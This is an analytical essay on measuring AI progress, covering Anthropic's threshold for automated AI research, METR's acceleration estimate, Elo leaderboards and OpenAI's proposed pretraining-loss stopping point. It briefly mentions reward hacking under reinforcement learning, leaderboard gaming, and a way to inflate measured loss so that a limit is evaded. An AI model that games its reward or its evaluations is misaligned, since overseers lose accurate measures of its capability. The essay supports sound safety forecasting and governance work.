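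The dispute matters most to forecasters who expect danger after another jump in capability as large as an earlier one. The jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, for example, was about 7 points. At 15.5 points a year, another 7 points would take less than six months. But if the tests caused all of the acceleration, a point gained since 2024 represents only about half as much capability as an earlier point, so an equal jump would require 13 points and take ten months. Forecasters who only want to predict next year's score can use the newer rate in either case, as long as the tests keep changing in the same way.

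### What would settle it

Epoch AI could test Lewis's explanation by refitting the index with benchmarks of similar slope and a constant mix of subjects. His explanation would fail if the 2024 bend remained, and would look right if the bend shrank in proportion to the change in slopes. The benchmarks would have to be easy enough for models from 2023 and hard enough for those from 2026, and Epoch AI describes the shortage of such benchmarks as the main limit on its analysis.

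WeirdML V2, the coding test mentioned in the opening section, comes closest, and it shows no acceleration. Lewis sees this as support for his view, because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope throughout. Epoch AI points out that only about a year of the benchmark's results predate reasoning models, which is too little to reliably detect a change in the trend.

Tests outside mathematics and programming would help more. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration all concentrate on those two subjects, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. If scores on a long-running test of a subject such as legal drafting or laboratory planning also began rising faster in 2024, a change in the mix of subjects could not explain it. If they did not, AI progress probably sped up only in the subjects developers trained it on, which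 is a narrower finding than either chart seems to show. The available evidence fits this narrower finding best, but it doesn't rule out a broader acceleration, because nobody has tested for one properly.

### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

The size of an acceleration helps determine whether Anthropic has reached the threshold for automated research in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company wants to know when AI has begun to speed up AI research, because every other danger could then develop very quickly. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress "for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI R&D".

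Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic compares the current rate both with what it would otherwise expect and with "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D", where "extended" means over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Hiring, more compute and general gains in productivity don't count. Finally, the acceleration must seem likely to grow if the trend continues.

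In April 2026, Anthropic clarified what it meant by doubling, after readers found the wording unclear. A footnote now defines doubling the rate as making two years of baseline progress in one year.

That definition compares years with years, but it still depends on the choice of scale. Applying it requires an estimate of where two more years at the old pace would have led. AI has passed those levels only at the new pace, so the estimate has to come from extending the old trend, and the result depends on the axis on which that trend is drawn as a straight line. In an extreme example, if time horizons are measured in hours and double every seven months, the number of hours gained each year is 3.3 times the number gained the year before. A straight line through the hours would therefore show a "dramatic acceleration" every year, with no change in the pace of research. The policy's own example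 uses effective compute and doubles the rate on a logarithmic scale.

Crossing the threshold would make the models "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy, so any Risk Report on them with significant redactions would need at least one external review. Anthropic would not have to stop training. But if it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would have to delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

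### METR's measurement of 1.9

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company trying to measure the acceleration. Its evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

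The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, describes AECI as covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal and public benchmarks, so AECI scores cannot be compared with Epoch index scores.

METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. After also considering other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

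The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including models Anthropic had not released raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic released Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw two possible reasons for this, either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Anthropic's policy refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whose models provide the baseline, so either 1.4 or 1.9 could be the relevant number.

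METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that might help other developers move faster. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

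### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the unpublished version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

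In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning.

By early November Anthropic had moved closer to this view. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. After comparing the public report with the policy, Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

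The threshold's wording favours Cotra. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling, and automation need only plausibly be a substantial cause. The estimate was 1.9 and had been rising, with an interval that extends to 2.8, so it is hard to deny that a doubling should at least be expected. The best counterargument is that the baseline should include other companies, which would give a figure of 1.4.

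Anthropic's filing came nearly four months after mid-July, when METR thinks the warning may have been due. At double the 2025 pace, AI would progress as much in that time as it did in nearly eight months of 2025.

### The same scores with another spacing

The estimate of 1.9 also depends on every AECI point representing the same amount of capability. In an invented example, a company's best model rises from 130 to 150 over a 20-month baseline period, or 12 points a year. It then rises to 172.8 over the next year, and this gain of 22.8 points is 1.9 times the baseline rate. The spacing could be slightly different, with each point representing 0.5% more capability than the point below it, or 0.5% less. All three versions rank the models in the same order, and a point at 150 is the same size in each.

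| Spacing | Baseline gain per year | Gain in the latest year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All points equal | 12.0 | 22.8 | 1.9 |
| Each point 0.5% larger than the last | 11.4 | 24.1 | 2.1 |
| Each point 0.5% smaller than the last | 12.6 | 21.5 | 1.7 |

If the spacing increased by about a quarter of a percent per point, the ratio would be exactly 2, and nobody can measure the spacing of a benchmark index that precisely. The range from 1.7 to 2.1 is narrower than METR's statistical interval, so spacing is not the largest source of uncertainty. But collecting more scores could narrow METR's interval without showing which spacing is right.

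The dispute over 2024 also affects this ratio, because METR's baseline lies almost entirely after the bend that Epoch AI found. If newer tests exaggerated progress in that period, the baseline rate is overstated and the true ratio is above 1.9. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks have since become better at separating its own latest models, the recent rate is overstated and the true ratio is below 1.9. AECI relies mainly on internal benchmarks, so outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

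Small differences in the ratio become large ones when forecasters use it to work out how much AI is helping researchers. Cotra's reasoning starts from effective compute. If training compute and better methods used to contribute equally to its growth and only methods have sped up, then doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve three times as fast. For an overall ratio $R$, methods must improve $2R - 1$ times as fast. Methods in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter about equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods:

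$$L = (2R - 1)^2$$

A ratio of 2 gives a ninefold speed-up in labour. Cotra also allows for a smaller speed-up in methods, which gives a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. For the ratios in the table, the formula gives speed-ups of about 6 (for a ratio of 1.7), 8 (for 1.9) and 10 (for 2.1). METR's ratio of 1.4, which includes all developers, gives only about 3. These figures also assume that AECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

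Cotra's forecast depends on this speed-up continuing to grow. A simple extrapolation, in which faster research produces better AI and better AI speeds up research again, reaches superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. METR also had access to data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and how much AI speeds up particular work. Some of that evidence may not depend on the spacing of an index. For example, if a project that took a team a month in 2025 now takes a week, the work is about four times as fast regardless of the capability scale used.

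## Elo ratings: chess engines and chatbot leaderboards

Every benchmark has a highest possible score, so Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks to its index. Contests seem to avoid this problem, because the opponents get better too. An Elo rating condenses the results of many contests into one number per competitor. Chess federations have used the system for more than fifty years, and the best-known chatbot leaderboard uses a closely related one.

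### From rating points to odds

If one player's rating is $x$ points above another's, the formula predicts that the stronger player will score a share

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-x/400}}$$

of the points, with a draw counting as half a win. If there are no draws, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of games, a lead of 200 means 76%, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one, or 91%. Players who do better than predicted gain points, and those who do worse lose them.

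Only differences between ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a player rated 2,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,000. But each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, about 1.78. (Item response theory uses the same curve, with a test question as the opponent.)

The related Bradley-Terry model gives each player a strength $s = 10^{R/400}$, where $R$ is the Elo rating. The chance that A beats B is then

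$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

Strength has a true zero, because a player with zero strength would lose to everyone else. It also has true ratios, which correspond to ratios of winning odds. If B beats C with odds of three to one and A is twice as strong as B, then A beats C with odds of six to one. B therefore has a 75% chance of beating C, and A has an 86% chance.

The Elo and Bradley-Terry scales are both legitimate, but they give different lead times. Suppose a program has risen from 800 to 1,200 Elo, gaining 50 points a year, and will become dangerous once it improves by the same amount again. On the Elo scale, it becomes dangerous at 1,600, which is eight years away. On the Bradley-Terry scale, its strength has risen from 100 to 1,000, so it becomes dangerous at 1,900. That corresponds to an Elo rating of only about 1,312, which is little more than two years away.

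### Fifty years of computer chess

Chess shows how such forecasts would have turned out, because computers have already passed through the whole human range. The table combines ratings from Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) with tournament records. The last column gives the share of points the formula predicts against a human rated 2,800, roughly world champion level.

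| Year | Program | Rating | Points gained per year | Expected score against 2,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | 800 | – | 0.001% |
| 1968 | Mac Hack VI | 1,529 | 66 | 0.07% |
| 1978 | Chess 4.6 | 2,040 | 51 | 1.2% |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,552 | 51 | 19% |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | 19 | 64% |
| 2020 | Best program on the Swedish list | 3,558 | 47 | 99% |

A rating of 800 is beginner level, 2,200 usually marks a master, and a grandmaster needs 2,500. The highest human rating so far is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, from 2014. By these figures, computers took 49 years to get from beginner level to better than any human, although AI Impacts could not find a reliable source for the 1957 rating.

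Chess engines gained about 510 Elo points from 1968 to 1978 and about 510 more from 1978 to 1988. The next 350 points took 18 years, but part of this slowdown comes from a change in what was rated. Deep Thought was a purpose-built machine that played people, whereas the Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other on standard computers. On the Swedish list alone, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found fairly regular progress between 1984 and 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 that equaled about four years of normal progress and was partly caused by new hardware.

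Regan instead concludes that gains flatten out over time. He rated programs by comparing their moves with those of a strong engine, Rybka 3, and he warns that this method probably stops distinguishing between players at some rating below 3,100. The flattening may therefore be an artifact of his method.

Progress looks much less regular when measured by expected score against a world champion. Between 1957 and 1978 programs gained 1,240 Elo points, more than half of the human range, but their expected score rose only from almost nothing to 1.2%. A forecaster in 1978 who extended the past decade's gain in expected score along a straight line would have predicted an even match near the end of the 24th century. The same method applied to Elo ratings would have predicted one in 1993.

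The Elo forecast was far better, though still too early. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but only by 3½–2½, after losing to him 4–2 the year before. The matches were too short to show which was stronger. The rating of the best program on the Swedish list passed the highest human rating in 2006, the year the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to a program on an ordinary computer. The forecast was four years too early for Deep Blue's win and 13 years too early for the best program's rating to pass the highest human rating.

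A chess engine goes from scoring 10% of the points against a given human player to scoring 90% fairly quickly. This takes a gain of about 760 Elo points, or 15 years at the pace of the 1970s and 1980s. Engines overtook weak players decades before strong ones, so a gradual rise in Elo rating could look like a sudden breakthrough to each player.

Forecasters also disagreed about what would produce further gains. In early experiments at Bell Labs, having the program Belle search one ply (a move by one side) deeper added about 200 points to its rating, but a later experiment found smaller gains at greater depths. In 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The Deep Thought team predicted that deeper search would bring a rating of 3,400. Regan judges that Deep Blue's strength fell between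 the two projections.

### When the best players almost always draw

Elo ratings become harder to interpret near perfect play. Suppose the stronger of two chess engines wins 2% of games and draws the rest. It scores 51% of the available points, which the formula converts into a lead of only 7 Elo points, even though the weaker engine never wins.

Tournament organisers therefore start games from positions that favour one side, and each pair of engines plays every position twice, swapping colours. The developers of Stockfish, a leading engine, report that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17 and won four times as many of these game pairs as it lost. With drawn pairs excluded, that four-to-one ratio would amount to a lead of 241 points. The measured improvement depends heavily on how testers choose the positions and count the draws.

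Draws may also set a ceiling on ratings. Regan argues that today's strong engines could probably draw some of their games against any opponent, even a perfect one. If an engine drew half its games against such an opponent, it would score at least 25%, and the opponent could not earn a rating more than 191 points higher by playing it. A forecaster who extended the trend past that ceiling would predict a rating no player could reach.

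Ratings from different pools of players are not comparable either. In December 2025 the engine testers CCRL (2025) rated Stockfish 17.1 at 4,081 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. In a list posted in August 2026, CCRL rated the same program at 3,797 in a variant that shuffles each side's pieces separately. Each list has its own opponents and arbitrary zero, so the 284-point gap doesn't show that Stockfish plays one variant better than the other.

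### Chatbot leaderboards

LMArena's Chatbot Arena has applied the same idea to language models since 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. LMArena used Elo ratings at first, then switched to scores from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes. A 100-point lead still means voters prefer the higher-rated model's answers about 64% of the time, with ties counted as half.

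These scores measure voters' preferences, which depend only partly on capability. If both answers to an easy question are correct, the vote depends on tone, length and layout, so a much more capable model may gain few points. Voters may also fail to notice mistakes. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so has a commercial interest, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It also describes a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for the leaderboard, that answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

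Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examines data from two million comparisons. Many of them worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between the two copies. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

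LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores are within the expected noise and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objects to the paper's simulations, which showed much larger boosts, because the size of the boost depends on how much the simulated versions vary, and the researchers chose that variation. According to LMArena, its rules on testing had been public since March 2024, and any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

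Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, as LMArena says, but not the advantage of picking the version that suits the voters' taste. The software developer Simon Willison made a similar objection to LMArena's first response. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both strong candidates on the company's internal tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097. If that gap is real, more votes will not remove it. On a leaderboard where the top score rises by 100 points a year, choosing the higher-scoring version would look like four and a half months of progress.

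Training on data from the site may have a larger effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in one stage of training from zero to 70%, their model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That is a gain of about 200 points by the Elo formula, but the training brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that an AI judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

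Bradley-Terry scores can compare models that were never matched directly, but only through a chain of shared opponents. A trend over several years depends on these chains to link old models to new ones. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had largely stopped appearing in comparisons, without any announcement. Removing so many can weaken those links and make the trend less reliable.

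### A forecast based on Elo

Despite these problems, ratings can still help to predict other results. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a project with the evaluation company Apollo Research, used them to forecast how well AI agents would do on three benchmarks. They fitted a straight line from release date to Chatbot Arena rating, then an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score:

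$$z = ct + d \qquad\qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Here $t$ is the release date, $z$ the rating, $y$ the benchmark score, and the other letters are fitted constants. The straight line makes the forecast depend on the spacing of the Elo scale. A straight line would have fitted Bradley-Terry strengths badly, because strength grows exponentially when the rating rises steadily.

In tests on past results from 38 models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the leading models, compared with 12.5 for predicting directly from the date. A score based on several benchmarks had a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo because nearly all the leading models had public ratings.

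They made separate forecasts for models in a simple setup and in the best setup anyone had built. For January 2026, they predicted scores of 54% with the simple setup and 87% with the best one on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering and sets the level of a human expert at 1, they predicted 0.73 for the simple setup.

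The forecasts for the best setups were fairly accurate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 6 points below the forecast for January. The forecast reached that score around October 2025, so in January AI was about three months behind it. Pimpale and colleagues expected 90% around March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed that in April. AI was ahead of the forecast on Cybench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 76.5% of the exercises by autumn 2025, though with ten attempts at each.

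The forecast for simple setups was much too low. With a setup that gave it little more than a command line, Opus 4.5 solved about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a score the forecast curve reaches only in late 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for reasoning models. Developers were also training models directly on coding tasks, which may have raised coding scores more than chatbot ratings. If so, models with a given rating were better at coding than models with the same rating had been in early 2025, and even a perfect forecast of ratings would have given the wrong date.

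### Attack and defence

Elo suits dangers that are themselves contests. Whether AI can break into a well-defended network depends on the defenders as well as the attackers, and both are improving. If defenders lead attackers by $G$ points and danger begins when the lead falls to $x$, the lead time is

$$T = \frac{G - x}{r_a - r_d}$$

where $r_a$ and $r_d$ are the yearly gains of attackers and defenders. Suppose defenders lead by 200 points, so that 24% of attacks succeed, and danger begins at 50%, when the lead is zero. If attackers gain 150 points a year and defenders 100, the lead time is four years. A forecaster who watched only the attackers would put it at 16 months, which would be right only if the defenders stopped improving.

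The rating has to come from contests between real attackers and defenders, since votes on chatbot answers would not measure skill at attack or defense. Like the time horizon, the rating describes a single attempt, so it understates the threat from attackers who can retry.

Elo is a poor measure of dangers that involve no opponent. For example, the risk that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen depends on whether its instructions work. If experts preferred one model's instructions to another's by ten to one, the Elo gap would be 400 points whether both sets of instructions worked or neither did.

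Many real targets fall between these two cases because their defences hardly improve. A hospital that never updates its software is like a chess player whose rating has stopped rising. Attackers rated 400 points above it would succeed 91% of the time, and another 400 points would raise that only to 99%.

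## Pretraining loss: the 2026 proposal for common limits

Measuring pretraining loss requires only text that the model has not seen, not opponents or exam questions. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for 13 models and argued that AI developers should use loss to agree on points at which they would stop. Twelve days later, Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's curve and his reasons for not basing a limit on loss alone.

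### From probabilities to loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the beginning and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The tester looks up the probability of the token that did come next, then moves on by one. Say the model gave 10% to "really", 20% to "like" and 5% to "chocolate". Its loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

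$$L = -\frac{\ln 0.10 + \ln 0.20 + \ln 0.05}{3} \approx 2.30$$

This number is also called the log-perplexity. The perplexity is $e^L$, which is 10 here, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone guessing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's figures are much lower because it tests its models on computer code, which is more predictable than English.

A good predictor is also a good compressor. A token to which the model gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a million tokens of code take about 1.43 million bits at a loss of 0.99 nats per token and 1.10 million at a loss of 0.76. Pachocki thinks the intelligence of modern AI comes from this compression. In his account, developers train a compressor on vast amounts of data, and most of their other methods only use what it has learned.

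A tiny fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy to predict. In a program of 1,000 tokens, for example, 990 might be brackets, repeated names and routine phrases. The other ten depend on understanding what the program is for, and the program runs only if all ten are right. If a better model raises the probability of the right choice at each of the ten from 50% to 95%, average loss over the program falls by $10 \times \ln(1.9)/1000$, or about 0.006, while the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 60%. A model can also lower its loss by just as much by getting better at guessing how programmers word their comments, which may not enable it to do anything new.

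Loss also has a floor, since part of any text is arbitrary. No model, however intelligent, can reliably predict which of two equally good names a programmer chose for a variable. Nobody knows where the floor is for OpenAI's code. If it is zero, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removes 23% of the error that a model could remove, but if it is 0.6, the same fall removes 59%.

### What Pachocki proposes

OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. In an account of how OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5, the software company Weights & Biases explains that private code is much less likely than public test questions to leak into training data. Models are trained on huge amounts of internet text, which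 often includes those questions or close variants, so a higher benchmark score may reflect memorization.

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity | Models or abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.90 | 2.47 | GPT-4o, o1 and o3 |
| 0.88 | 2.40 | GPT-4.5 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Models begin to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

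Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. "We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that The Rupture Brief quotes. Developers can measure loss during pretraining, so a loss limit could halt a run before reinforcement learning has turned the model into a capable agent.

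Loss also reflects improvements in methods, which a count of operations leaves out. This is a considerable advantage now that Anthropic has advanced the frontier with runs below California's compute threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from the days after publication. The commenter Tenobrus was unsure that loss was exactly the right metric for pacing but thought it was much better than compute alone. Cotra called loss a natural metric to build limits around. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, connected the proposal with the White House Accords, in which AI developers had agreed to establish safety standards.

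OpenAI concedes some weaknesses. The set of held-out code is small, as Mowshowitz notes, and Pachocki says he does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. That range includes the loss equivalent to a perplexity of exactly 2, or one bit per token, but this round number is not linked to any particular danger. Pachocki also hesitated to publish the figures because they let competitors see more clearly where OpenAI stands.

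Enforcement is also weak. In a November 30 essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". According to The Rupture Brief, neither their essay nor Pachocki's provides for outside checks, so each company would judge its own compliance.

### The bend of February 2026

METR's researchers responded within two days. Cotra and Denain fitted two lines, with a fall of 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model that also appears on the company's chart.

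Loss fell unevenly during the slow period, by nearly 0.09 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and then by about 0.002 in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and the switch to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3.

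The bend may have occurred because OpenAI trained larger models, found better methods or put more code into the training data. Each cause has different implications for a forecast. Growth from larger runs depends on spending, whereas a shift towards code would lower loss on code without a matching gain elsewhere. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis, which would help separate larger runs from better methods. Losses on other kinds of text would help identify a shift towards code.

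The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although this happened in 2024, too early to explain a bend in 2026. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 4% fewer tokens, loss per token would rise by about 0.036 with no change in the model. That would hide some real progress before 2026, and correcting for it would reduce the sevenfold speed-up to roughly fivefold.

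Ord's other worry, that recent models train on more code, would fit the timing better. Ivanov offers some evidence against it. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and the three sets of results agreed closely. But OpenAI's training recipe may differ from those of the open-weight developers, and only OpenAI can run the same check on its own models.

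METR's explanation for the lack of a similar bend in the Epoch index is that models differ in how well they use additional output. Testers could check this by scoring old and new models at several fixed output lengths.

### Lead times in units of loss

If the warning comes at a loss of 0.76 and danger begins between 0.68 and 0.70, the lead time is 5 to 6 months at the new pace and 2.7 to 3.6 years at the old one. No other metric in use has had a change of pace that affects the estimate this much.

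Setting the danger level by analogy also raises the problem of scale. A forecaster might expect danger after one more improvement as large as the one from 0.99 to 0.76, and assume that loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year.

| How the forecaster counts the improvement | Next level of loss | Wait from 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fall in loss | 0.53 | 18 months |
| Equal fall in perplexity | 0.46 | 23 months |
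| Equal share of the error above a floor of 0.6 | 0.67 | 7 months |

Loss and perplexity give fairly similar estimates because the relationship between them is nearly linear over this range. The unknown floor on loss matters much more. If it is 0.6, no model will ever reach 0.53 or 0.46, so an alarm set at either level would never go off.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomes the publication of OpenAI's data and calls loss an excellent research tool. Developers can use it, for example, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He has long experience with such forecasts and led the 2020 research at OpenAI that found loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises. He wants to set limits so that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, does not happen without human oversight.

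oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article, lists the three drawbacks he sees in loss as a basis for a limit. It does not register gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it through choices in training and evaluation, and a limit on it may push them towards riskier methods. For the missing gains he compares pretraining loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

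| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The gap of 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 arose entirely after pretraining. GPT-4.5 is an even bigger problem for a limit on loss. Its loss is 0.026 below o3's, which is more than a year of progress at the pace of 2022 to 2025, yet its index is 12 points lower. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

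The same table gives some support to Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both date from before OpenAI merged reasoning into its main series, and the one whose loss is 0.028 lower has an index 10 points higher. Loss may therefore be a decent guide among models that have had similar later training. But this ratio doesn't hold in 2026. If it did, the recent fall in loss would have added about 56 points a year to the index. The record on the Epoch index, which has different but broadly similar units, rose by 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5.

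### Moving the number without changing the model

A developer that wanted to stay above a limit could make its model's loss look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because the test text will eventually contain a Z, which the model gave zero probability, but it could be arbitrarily capable in every other way.

A developer could also raise its model's measured loss by milder means. If it took 10% of the probability from each prediction and spread it evenly over the whole vocabulary, the order of the model's guesses would stay the same. Each correct token would keep about 90% of its former probability, so loss would rise by nearly $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105. That equals eight months of progress at the recent pace, and the developer could undo the change as soon as the test was over. An inspector with access to the model would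 probably notice this change. It would be harder to object if a developer reduced the share of code in its training data and gave a commercial reason.

Honest developers also routinely make choices that change a model's loss. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that loss depends on the tokenizer, the size of its vocabulary and the text used in the test. O'Shei would rather have developers test what a model does in an isolated environment, including whether it stays within the access it has been given. Such tests measure dangerous behavior more directly, but they need a model that can already act, so they come later than a measurement of loss.

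### What a cap would leave growing

Kaplan's third objection is that if a limit stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". One danger is that reinforcement learning rewards outputs even when they score well only because the model has found a way to cheat.

Ivanov's data give a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. His formula predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date, and accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. If dangerous AI were 24 points away, a cap that held loss fixed would extend the lead time from 22 months to 42. Across that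 interval, the lead time under the cap could be from 32 to 60 months.

Ivanov suggests that halving the pace might even be the right amount of slowdown. Twenty extra months would be valuable to anyone working on monitoring. However, a cap would probably speed up progress in reinforcement learning, because money and staff would move there from pretraining. If Kaplan is right about the dangers of reinforcement learning, 24 points gained that way could also be worse than 24 points gained in the ordinary way.

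### Why the two companies' curves cannot be laid over each other

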